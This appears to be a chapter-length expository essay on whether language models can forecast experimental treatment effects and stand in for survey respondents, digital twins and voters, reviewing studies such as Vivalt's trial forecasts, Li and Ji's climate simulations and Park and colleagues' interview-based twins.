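A forecaster can also skip the simulated participants, describe the planned experiment to a model, and ask how large the effect will be. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested this with much newer models. The models forecast the results of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials. Those results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. The models saw the researchers' registered plans and could not search the web.

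AI models wrote the forecasting questions from the plans, without access to the finished papers. They produced 14,103 questions, but most had no matching number in the papers, and 1,459 from 36 papers passed all the checks. The checks on how well each question matched its result were done without access to the forecasts, so they could not favour questions with accurate forecasts.

To compare trials with different outcomes, Vivalt divides each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome. For a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, one SD is 50 percentage points. The table compares GPT-6 Astra's errors with those of two simpler methods on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026.

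| Method | Median miss (SD) | Average miss (SD) | RMSE (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.187 |
| Combining earlier studies of the same intervention (older, separate set of trials) | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.308 |

On an evenly split question, GPT-6 Astra's median error would be 2.7 points and its average error 4.9. The average is higher because the model was far off on a few papers. Its median error was about a third lower, and its average error a fifth lower, than those from guessing the average effect of the other papers. This is a real improvement, but the simple guess was already fairly good because most effects in these trials are small.

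GPT-6 Astra's forecasts had 47% less squared error than always predicting zero, which gives an RMSE of 0.200. Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the trial results. When Vivalt subtracted that part for the questions with known standard errors, the forecasts had 62% less squared error than always predicting zero.

Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra exaggerate effects only slightly. The real effect rose by 0.86 to 0.90 SD for each SD of predicted effect, so their forecasts need shrinking by at most a seventh, compared with about half for GPT-4. The two studies differ in too many ways to say what caused the improvement. Vivalt's models are newer, the experiments come from another field, and the models gave forecasts instead of acting as participants. Of the six models Vivalt tested, GPT-5.1 was clearly the worst, and the other five had nearly equal errors.

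For each effect, the models also gave a range that was meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and about 80% of the ranges did. Effects with wider ranges were harder to predict. In moral judgment, by contrast, GPT-5's stated confidence had almost no relation to its errors. A ministry could use the ranges to decide which letters to test on real people first.

Forecasts were more accurate for longer plans, so a model would probably do worse with a one-line description of a policy. A detailed plan can include the results of a pilot study, which are a strong hint about the outcome. A model wouldn't have that hint for an idea that nobody has yet worked out in detail.

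Even Recht, citing Vivalt's results, accepts that "For prediction, LLMs are excellent". The same results lead Vivalt to ask what an economics study adds if a model could have forecast its findings, and whether economists should attempt more ambitious projects.

Economics trials often record what people do, such as whether they save money or turn up for work, so these forecasts probably cover behaviour as well as survey answers. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) had already used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments, in which researchers observe people's behaviour in real settings.

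## Does a prediction of what people say carry over to what they do?

Most tests of simulated respondents compare their answers with people's answers, whereas field experiments can measure actions such as purchases or donations. How well a simulation that predicts answers also predicts actions depends partly on how closely people's actions match their words. Psychologists had found many mismatches between the two long before language models existed.

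### Milgram and the psychiatrists

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told volunteers they were helping with a study of memory. Each volunteer tested a man in the next room on word pairs and, after every mistake, pressed a switch that supposedly gave him a stronger shock, up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and received no shocks, but he cried out as if in pain while an experimenter told the volunteer to continue.

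Milgram also described the procedure to forty psychiatrists, who expected about one person in a thousand to give the highest shock. In the version described to them, 25 of 40 people did, which is 500 times the forecast according to *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014). The better-known figure of 26 out of 40 comes from a version in which the man did not cry out.

Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% reached the maximum. The rate depended heavily on the set-up. When another person pressed the switch and the volunteer only read out the words, 37 of 40 continued to the end. When volunteers could choose the voltage, one of 40 chose the maximum, and when the man was a friend or relative, three of 20 continued to the end. A persona listing a volunteer's age, party and religion would have fitted that volunteer equally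 well in every version, so a forecaster also needed to know the set-up.

Researchers have since found many problems with the usual account of these experiments. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments*, used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant to show that in 18 of 23 versions, volunteers who fully believed in the shocks gave weaker ones on average than volunteers who had doubts. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 recordings and found that none of the people who reached 450 volts had followed the whole procedure. Many read out the next question while the man was screaming and could not have heard it. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, draws on archival work to argue that Milgram adjusted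 the procedure until compliance was high, then reported the results selectively as a lesson about obedience.

Even if these serious objections to Milgram's conclusions about human nature are right, the psychiatrists' forecast was still far too low. Perry has written that only half of the volunteers fully believed the experiment was real, and that 66% of those disobeyed. On those figures, 34% of the believers obeyed, which is more than 200 times the rate the psychiatrists expected.

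### Flowers, a racist remark and six mice

People also mispredict their own behavior. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked students, some weeks before a charity flower sale, whether they would buy a flower. 83% said they would, and 43% did. In another study, students expected to give away an average of $2.44 of a $5 payment, while students who actually received the money gave $1.53. The students' predictions about other people were much closer. They thought 56% of their fellow students would buy a flower and that the average gift would be $1.83. Emily Balcetis and colleagues later found that people from more collectivist cultures predict their own generosity more accurately, so the size of the error varies between populations.

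Kerry Kawakami and colleagues (2009) studied reactions to racism. A student sat in a room with a Black man and a white man, both actors. The Black man lightly bumped the white man's knee on his way out, and in some versions the white man then made a racist remark about him. Afterwards the student chose one of the two as a partner for a task. Among students who only imagined hearing the remark, 17% said they would choose the white man. Among those who heard it, 63% chose him, and they were much less upset than the first group had expected to be. The gap is very wide, though the percentages are rough because the study had only 120 participants across several conditions. Students could also have chosen the white man without approving of what he said.

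People's answers about what they would do don't always make them look better than they are. Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) staged a real version of the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants saw a cage with five mice and a cage with one, and learned that the five would get a painful shock unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was actually shocked. More people were willing to do harm for the greater good than hypothetical answers suggested. In the experiment, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of a separate group that only read about the situation said they would.

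The participants who made the decision about real mice had also answered the usual written dilemmas about sacrificing people, and those answers did not predict who would press the button. Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene objected that psychologists use such dilemmas to study how people think, which doesn't require the answers to predict behaviour. That is a fair defence of the dilemmas, but it doesn't support using the answers as forecasts.

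*What we say and what we do*, by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), is more encouraging. Participants could keep money at the cost of painful shocks to another person, and they kept more than people said they would in a hypothetical version. But as the researchers added detail to the hypothetical version, the answers moved closer to the real choices. The researchers also tried to ensure that participants believed the shocks were real, which was the weak point in Milgram's work. Participants met the other person, saw the room and felt a sample shock, and the researchers excluded anyone who expressed disbelief.

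### What a model can learn from text

Much of what people write about moral conduct describes what they would do, or what they think others should do. A model could learn these statements very well and still be wrong about the behaviour. If the model knows nothing about an action except what the person's answer would reveal, and the relationships are roughly linear, then

$$r_{\text{prediction, action}} = r_{\text{prediction, answer}} \times r_{\text{answer, action}}.$$

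If predictions correlate at 0.9 with people's answers, and those answers correlate at 0.3 with what people do, then the predictions correlate at only 0.27 with what people do.

Besides correlating imperfectly with behavior, survey answers can overstate how many people will act. Suppose 20% of adults say in the health ministry's survey that they would register an objection to deemed consent, but only 4% ever fill in the form. A model that reproduced the survey perfectly would overstate the number of objections fivefold.

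On the other hand, training text also contains news reports, histories and research papers about what people did. A current model's training text certainly includes accounts of Milgram's experiment, so its answers about that experiment would be worthless as a test. But the model may also have learned that people often fail to fill in forms, and whether it uses that knowledge could depend on the question. Epley and Dunning's students were better at predicting other people than themselves. Asking a model what share of adults will file an objection resembles predicting other people, while asking a persona "Would you object?" resembles predicting oneself. This is only an analogy and needs testing.

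### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether simulations that give realistic answers also predict the effects of an intervention. It uses an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Each participant received either no intervention or one of 11 meant to increase concern about climate change, such as writing a letter to a future generation.

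The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and one action. Participants could work through up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and each completed page paid for planting a tree. This took time and effort, though it was still part of an online study. Li and Ji put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100.

They then had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku answer as each participant, using a profile that included age, education, possessions and politics. For comparison, they fitted two kinds of regression to the same facts.

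| Method | Average miss on a person's answers, in points | Average miss on a treatment effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| Models given only the profile | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Models asked to reason from the person's values | mixed changes | 5.4 to 5.8 |

When given only the profile, the models were almost as close to people's answers as the regressions were, but their errors on treatment effects were about twice as large. Action was the hardest outcome to predict by both measures. The models missed people's tree-planting scores by 41 to 43 points on average, compared with 15 to 18 points for belief and policy support.

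However, the regressions had a large advantage. Li and Ji trained a separate one for each condition, on 80% of the real answers from that condition, so each regression was based on data from people who had received the intervention it was predicting. This method could not have forecast the effect of a new intervention. Still, the comparison shows that two methods can predict equally realistic answers but very different effects.

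Always predicting no effect would be a more informative baseline. In the original experiment, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues found that the best intervention strengthened belief by only 2.3%, that none increased tree planting and that several reduced it. The measured effects within each country are also noisy, because the average country had only about 80 people per condition. Even a perfect forecast of the true effects would have missed many of the measured ones by several points.

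The simulations were also no more accurate about effects in the countries where their answers were more realistic. Across countries, the rank correlation between error in the answers and error in the effects was 0.10, where 1 would mean that both ranked the countries identically. For GPT-4o-mini, three countries were among both the ten with the most realistic answers and the ten with the most accurate effects, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

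### Choosing the wrong prompt

Suppose the ministry tries several prompts, keeps the one that best reproduces last year's survey on organ donation, and uses it to predict the effect of a letter. Li and Ji tested this procedure. They compared prompts on 5,093 people who had received no intervention, as a forecaster would have to do before an experiment, and then used two of the prompts on the full data.

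One prompt added the real answers of six similar people from the same country and condition. With this prompt, all three models gave their most realistic answers, which were off by 22.8 to 25.0 points. But it made their predictions of effects less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. Gemini's average error in predicting effects on action rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points, and Claude's rose from 8.4 to 44.2.

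The other prompt asked the model to work out the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting the answers. This improved the predicted effects in eight of nine combinations and brought the models fairly close to the regressions fitted to data from real treated people. Because the prompt made some answers more realistic and others less so, the ministry would not have chosen it based on realism alone.

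The simulated people's beliefs also matched their actions too closely. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated with tree planting at 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with the six examples and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. The model seems to overestimate how much caring about the climate leads people to do the tedious task, when most of the variation among real people has other causes.

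That cannot fully explain the errors, because the reasoning prompt produced both the strongest link between belief and action and the most accurate effects. Li and Ji also told GPT-4o-mini that behaviour usually changes less, and more slowly, than attitudes. This reduced the error for action by 2 points for a message about scientific consensus, barely changed it for one about social norms, and increased it by 8 points for an exercise in imagining one's future self.

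In a further test, the researchers rewrote the interventions to argue against climate action. GPT-4o-mini's predictions for belief and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, but its predictions for tree planting followed no consistent pattern.

Two more climate experiments, with 20,785 participants in total, showed no consistent relationship between how realistic the models' answers were and how accurately they predicted effects. All the models were small, cheap and far behind the best ones of late 2026, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to a current model's errors. The warning about choosing prompts doesn't depend on the model in the same way, because checking answers alone doesn't measure effects.

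### Better results from field experiments

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from models that forecast results directly instead of playing participants. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, collected 276 field experiments from leading economics journals, on subjects such as job discrimination, household finance and enrolment in health care. They extracted 1,261 conclusions, one of which was that housing vouchers reduce employment. For each conclusion, a model read a description of the experiment and chose between the true conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship.

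GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time when it reasoned first and 75% when it did not. GPT-3.5 scored 68% and 61%. Guessing at random among the three options would give 33%, but journals publish few findings of no effect, so someone who ignored that option and tossed a coin between the other two would get close to 50%. Someone who assumed that most programmes work as intended would probably do better still. The test also covered only the direction of each effect, not its size.

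Chen and colleagues asked the model each question 20 times. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, so a user can't spot these errors by asking again and looking for disagreement. Nobody has a good account of what the 18% have in common. Chen and colleagues attribute some of the failures to topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but for GPT-4o with reasoning, the topic and tone of a conclusion explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy, which is no more than chance could produce.

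Accuracy was highest for papers published in 2024, after GPT-4o's training cutoff in October 2023. This is some evidence against memorization, but it is weaker than it looks because economists usually circulate a paper for years before a journal publishes it.

Vivalt's test on results from 2026 largely avoids that problem, and it also measures the size of effects. Some of its questions are about actions. One is about how different pricing schemes change the probability that a shop visitor buys something, and one of the studies examines limits on buying sugary drinks with American food benefits. Small average errors on a set like this are the best evidence so far that models can forecast behaviour. But the headline figures combine actions with other outcomes, so they don't show how much harder the actions were to predict.

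The studies can't establish that direct forecasts work for behaviour and personas do not, because Li and Ji used much weaker models and studied a different subject. Testing current models with both methods on the same donations, votes or purchases would settle the question.

### How an intention becomes a purchase

Companies have a strong interest in this question because they want to know what people will buy and usually have to ask them. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) uses 57 surveys from Colgate-Palmolive's market research, with 9,300 participants in total. In each survey, 150 to 400 Americans looked at an idea for a personal-care product and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to buy it. The products were hypothetical, so nobody could buy one.

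When GPT-4o gave ratings directly, it nearly always chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. Maier and colleagues therefore had it write a short reply instead. Software compared the reply's meaning with five reference statements, one for each rating, and divided the answer among the ratings, giving more weight to those whose statements were more similar to the reply. On a measure where 1 means identical distributions, the match with people's ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.88.

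The method also achieved "90% of human test–retest reliability". The team repeatedly split each survey's participants into two halves and calculated how well the products' average ratings in one half correlated with those in the other. The simulated averages correlated with the human ones 90% as strongly. If the two halves correlated at 0.64, for example, the model's correlation would be about 0.58.

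A perfect forecast could exceed the correlation between the two halves, which Maier and colleagues treat as the maximum, because both halves contain sampling error and a perfect forecast contains none. In this example the halves correlate at 0.64, so by the formula for megastudies a perfect forecast would correlate with either half at the square root of 0.64, or 0.8. The model would then have reached 72% of the maximum, not 90%. The team also wrote the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do less well on others.

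One of their side experiments produced results similar to Li and Ji's. When they left the demographic details out of the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash's simulated shoppers liked nearly everything, so their ratings matched the human distribution even better, at 0.91. But the model's score for telling popular ideas from unpopular ones fell from 92% to 50%.

The paper's title mentions only "purchase intent", and Maier and colleagues warn that simulated consumers cannot fully capture budgets, culture or exposure to marketing. But the trade news site PPC Land opened its report by saying that models can replicate "human consumer purchase decisions with 90% accuracy". PPC Land described stated intentions as decisions, and a ratio of two correlations as a rate of correct predictions.

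The consultancy BCG uses similar wording about its own test, saying that simulated panels predicted "the choices of real-world consumers" for a new drink with 92% accuracy. The test was a conjoint analysis, a kind of survey in which people choose between described products, so the consumers were not spending money in a shop.

Colgate-Palmolive uses "digital consumer twins" to screen scores of product ideas at a time, according to *The GenAI Focus Shifts to Innovation at Colgate-Palmolive* in MIT Sloan Management Review. Companies already screen ideas by asking people what they intend to buy, so an inexpensive simulation of that survey can still be useful even if the survey itself is a mediocre guide to sales.

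To test whether the simulated shoppers can forecast sales, the company would have to save their predictions before each launch and compare them with what shops sold afterwards. Even then, it would learn only about the ideas it chose to launch. If the simulated shoppers rejected a toothpaste that people would have bought, and the company dropped it, there would be no sales figures to check the prediction against.

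## Can models reproduce particular people, groups and disagreement?

A company ranking its toothpaste ideas only needs to know how much shoppers like each one on average. A health ministry preparing for deemed consent may also want to know which communities will object, and how strongly. Some researchers and companies go further and use digital twins to try to predict how individuals will respond.

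### How to build and score a twin

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built the 1,052 twins from two-hour interviews. An AI interviewer asked each participant for their life story and their views on current issues, and generated follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

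A twin's survey answer counted as correct if it matched the person's. The researchers dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. Even so, the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions, and clues to the answers for about four in ten. An example of a clue is someone mentioning that they are a full-time student, which suggests they probably have no supervisor at work.

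People don't always repeat their own answers, so the team divides a twin's accuracy by the participants' consistency. If people repeat 80% of their answers after two weeks and their twins match 68%, the twins score 85% (68/80), even though nearly a third of their answers are wrong. The often-quoted figure of 85% is a ratio of this kind.

For a late-2026 revision of the paper, the team ran the twins on Claude Opus 5.5:

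| Method | Survey answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Persona with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

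The ratios in the last column make every method look good, because giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% without using any information about the individual. The share of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency that each method closes is more informative. The twins with both sources close two-thirds of the gap, and the demographic personas close about a twentieth.

People's consistency is not a strict upper limit on a twin's accuracy, either. Suppose someone answers a question "yes" 89% of the time and "no" otherwise, depending on their mood. Two of their answers will match about 80% of the time, but a twin that always answers "yes" will be right 89% of the time.

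A conventional machine-learning program that used demographics and survey answers matched 72.6% of responses, almost the same as the best twins. However, it had to learn from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. The twins didn't need those answers, so a researcher can ask them questions nobody has asked before.

The extra detail did not improve predictions in the economic games, in which participants decided how much money to share or risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with both sources missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for the demographic personas and 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture people's values but not how they act on them when money is at stake.

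Three members of the team later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. The team designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. Outside researchers can apply for the survey answers but not the interviews, so they cannot rebuild the interview twins to check the results.

### Accurate twins that cannot tell people apart

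Twin-2K-500, a public dataset from Toubia and colleagues, allows more independent testing. In the first test, the digital twins built from it were 72% accurate, or 88% relative to people's own consistency when they answered the same questions twice. But many of the questions came from well-known studies that could have been in the model's training data, and the team did not compare the twins with simpler personas.

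*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, by a larger team that included several of the dataset's creators, addresses both problems. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. In all, 1,784 people took part, and the researchers put the same questions to their digital twins, which ran on GPT-4.1.

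| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, so a near miss earns partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the miss is one-sixth of the scale's range, so the accuracy is 83%. Because of this partial credit, random answers score 63%.

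The correlation measures something else, namely whether the people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same. A small invented example shows how far the two measures can diverge:

| Person's answer (1 to 7) | Twins A | Twins B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 |
| **Accuracy** | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| **Correlation** | 0 | 1 |

Twins A are accurate because everyone's answer is close to 5, but they don't show who feels more strongly. Twins B always answer one point too high but rank the people in the right order. If the ministry wanted to write to the people most likely to object, it would need twins like B.

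The real twins were closer to A. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. It is lower than the 0.28 that Dillion and colleagues got using seven facts about each person in 32 countries, though the questions were different. The twins' average answers were about as accurate as the average of ten real people.

The researchers also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset, but the best correlation among these was only 0.23. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between their best twins' answers and people's on survey questions with ordered options. Their statistic estimates how closely the opinions behind the answers agree, which usually gives a higher figure than correlating the answers themselves. The difference in questions probably explains more of the gap. Park and colleagues used questions from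 the General Social Survey about religion, family and politics, which people also discuss in a long interview about their lives. The 19 studies asked about many topics that the earlier answers barely covered. A twin of the retired nurse might therefore predict her views on abortion well but her reaction to a new donor form poorly.

### Five distortions, and how many of them detail removes

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* names five ways in which the twins differed from people:

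- **Insufficient individuation.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own.
- **Stereotyping.** The twins' answers were closer still to those of personas with only demographic facts.
- **Representation bias.** The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
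- **Ideological bias.** The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of algorithms that help employers choose whom to hire.
- **Hyper-rationality.** The twins tended to know the right answer to factual questions. They also ignored a default option in a newly designed test, where people were influenced by it, but showed a strong default effect in a famous one, probably because the published result was in the training text.

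The evidence for stereotyping is weaker than it looks, because even an excellent twin could give answers closer to a demographic persona's than to those of the person it simulates. People's answers contain some randomness that no twin can predict, while two personas run on the same model share most of its response tendencies.

Park and colleagues found that, with enough detail, a persona's answers can match the person's more often than they match those of a model given no information about the person. Their demographic personas agreed with that model on 75% of questions and with the person on 61%. Adding the interview and survey answers lowered agreement with the model to 64% and raised agreement with the person to 73%. The spread of answers also rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread.

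Across eight measures of distortion, the extra detail typically removed about half of the error. It did not reduce hyper-rationality in the economic games. The simulated effects in the five experiments were also still far too large, with a median of 4.9 times the human effect, compared with 8.2 times for demographic personas. These ratios are higher than the factor of two in the *Nature* study partly because the team divides each effect by the spread of the answers, which is too small in the simulations.

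### Errors about groups that cancel out

Suppose half of a country lives in cities, where 40% support deemed consent, and half in the countryside, where 60% do. A model that predicts 30% and 70% is wrong by ten points about both groups but right about the national figure of 50%. Even when errors don't cancel out, a large error about a small group can have little effect on the national estimate. If a religious community makes up 3% of the population, an error of 30 points about its members changes the estimate by less than one point.

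The survey company Verasight found errors of this kind in its first test of synthetic samples, in 2025. According to findings quoted by FlowingData, the models' estimates of voting intention and approval of President Trump were off by 4 to 23 points. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and it reached 15 for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump. The best model also almost never answered "don't know", while about 3% of people did. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* gives an average error of 10 points for groups and errors of up to 30 points for the smallest groups. Sampling error in the real survey may account for part of the largest errors. If the survey reached only 20 members of a group whose opinion was evenly split, its estimate would typically be off by about 11 points.

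The national figures were accurate only for familiar questions. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* reports an error of about four points on Trump's approval rating, which pollsters ask about constantly, and poor predictions on less common questions. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a later study by Morris, Leff and Enns, found the same problem with digital twins. A twin system called THESEUS was within 2.1 points on Trump's approval but as much as 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of twins from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, which is consistent with a fault in the model rather than too small a sample.

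Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* shows another way that models can miss minority answers. On questions where people could tick several options, the model chose some options less than 1% of the time even though more than 5% of people ticked them. A ministry that used simulated answers to learn people's reasons for objecting could miss a reason entirely and never prepare a response to it.

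Verasight has a financial interest in results like these, but Pew Research Center's results agree with them. Smith reports that when Pew compared surveys of digital twins with high-quality opinion polls in September 2026, the errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults.

Some groups repeat their own answers less consistently, which makes them harder for anyone to predict, so larger errors for a group do not always mean that the model represents its members less well. In Park and colleagues' study, the accuracy of demographic personas differed by 6.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups. For twins built from interviews and survey answers, the difference was 2.7 points, and people's own consistency differed by 3.5. Detailed self-reports removed most of the gap between education groups. But the gap in accuracy between people who attend religious services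 more and less often grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

### Why assistants lose disagreement

In a 2024 paper in *Political Analysis*, James Bisbee and colleagues warned that synthetic survey answers vary too little and that answers to different questions are too strongly correlated. The simulated population therefore has too few people who combine, say, left-wing views on tax with conservative views on abortion.

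SimBench, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, measures how well a model predicts the whole distribution of answers. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than giving every option the same probability. If 80% of people support a rule and 20% oppose it, an even split puts 30% of the answers on the wrong option. A model that predicts 62% and 38% puts 18% of them on the wrong option, so it scores

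$$100 \times \left(1 - \frac{18}{30}\right) = 40.$$

The benchmark divides by the average for the whole dataset instead of the figure for each question, which avoids dividing by zero when people are evenly split. The best score, 40.8, is modest given the undemanding baseline, and ten of the 45 models scored below zero.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, achieved that score. Larger models did better, and among eight models the scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Current models would probably score higher, though giving models more time to reason did not help. The models did best on ordinary opinion surveys and worse on choices such as gambles and moral dilemmas. On questions about conspiracy beliefs and manipulative personality traits, even the best models often did worse than simply predicting an even split among the answers, perhaps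 because developers train them to avoid expressing such views.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models, which continue a text, with the assistants that developers made from them by training on instructions and preferred replies. This training, called instruction tuning, raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement increased, and on the most divisive questions tuning lowered scores. On a yes-or-no question, tuning would start to lower scores at a split of about 76 to 24.

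A simplified case shows why. Suppose 60% of people would write that they support deemed consent, 40% would write that they oppose it, and a model gives "support" the probability $q$. When the model learns to predict text, its average penalty is

$$-\left[0.6\ln q + 0.4\ln(1-q)\right],$$

which is smallest when $q$ is 0.6. A model that ruled out opposition completely would pay an unlimited penalty the first time it met an opponent, so it learns to keep both views.

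Later training rewards the model for replies that raters prefer. If 60% of raters prefer "support" and 40% prefer "oppose", the average reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is largest when $q$ is 1. The model does best by always giving the majority's answer. In practice developers also penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, so it doesn't go all the way, but the pressure is towards one answer.

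Instruction tuning also makes models better at following the request to predict a population. Hu and colleagues estimate that this direct benefit added 6.5 points on average, while the loss of variety subtracted 1.7. The comparison is imperfect because they read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the assistants to write out percentages. Asking for percentages worked better for assistants, as it did for GPT-5 in Dillion and colleagues' study of moral judgments. Without it, the assistants would probably have done even worse on divisive questions.

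### Are differences between groups too large or too small?

Smith reports that Pew's synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. But *Necessary for What?* (2026), which compared models' answers with those of real survey panellists, finds that models make groups look more alike than they are. Both findings can be right, because the tests differ in their topics, the groups they compare and how they measure a difference.

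The choice of measure alone can reverse the conclusion. Imagine two equally large groups answering a question on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Real people | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Average in group 1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Average in group 2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Gap between the averages | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Correlation between group and answer | 0.38 | 0.71 |

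The simulation makes the gap between groups smaller. But the simulated members of each group hardly differ from one another, so a person's group predicts their answer much better than it does among real people. Using the same data, one researcher could report that the model flattens group differences and another that it stereotypes.

In Park and colleagues' study, the link between political ideology and opinion was too strong in demographic personas, by more than a narrower spread of answers alone would explain. People's attitudes had an average correlation of 0.26 with their ideology, compared with 0.57 for the personas. Shrinking the spread of answers to 70% of its real size, without changing anything else, would raise 0.26 to only about 0.37. In simulations based on interviews and survey answers, the correlation fell to 0.38.

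How models distort group differences also depends on the topic. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models against ten American and Canadian surveys on seven topics, including health, crime and politics. The models understated group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On specific questions, they erased differences in people's access to services and other experiences of daily life, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so some of the conflict between studies may come from their choice of model.

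*Necessary for What?* finds almost the opposite about daily life. Its models kept the differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. One possible reason is that it used panellists' recorded details, and a model given someone's income and job can infer a lot about their circumstances. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

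The details in a persona can also create differences that don't exist among real people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one demographic fact at a time and found that models reacted to every fact they received, including some that made no such difference among people. If the ministry's personas mention region, the model may treat it as a clue to people's views on organ donation just because it is mentioned. The ministry could change the region in a few hundred personas to see whether the answers change, but it would need real people's answers to know whether region should make a difference.

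Religion is a particular concern when predicting reactions to a policy on organ donation. On SimBench, the top models scored lower when asked about a specific group instead of the whole population. Their scores fell by 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 5.0 for political groups and 9.9 for groups defined by how religious people are. Hu and colleagues chose these questions because groups differ a lot on them, so the drop on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

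Ratto also compared the models with a simple rule that gave every group the survey's overall average. The rule was more accurate than the models' separate answers for each group. It needs a real survey to supply the average, but on these figures, a ministry with a national poll and no breakdown by religion would make smaller errors by assuming that every community thinks like the country as a whole than by asking a model how they differ. That assumption would still miss a community that was about to object almost unanimously, which the ministry could find out far more reliably by talking to its members.

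## Forecasts made before the outcome was known

The health ministry has to predict the reaction to deemed consent before the law changes. Researchers have rarely tested simulated respondents on outcomes that were not yet known. Most such tests have used elections, which suit the purpose because the date is fixed, the result is public, and pollsters have usually questioned the same voters.

### Fourteen Senate races

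Verasight simulated voters in 14 competitive Senate races in the American midterm elections of November 2026. It began with a table that divides the population into 21 million types of people, and adjusted it to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on how many Americans identify with each party. For each state, it drew 1,000 personas from the table and used GPT-6-sol to estimate how likely each one was to vote for each candidate. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared them with polling averages from the same day.

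The errors below are errors in the predicted margin between the Democrat and the Republican, so an error of 8 points means each candidate's share was off by about 4.

| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, in points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
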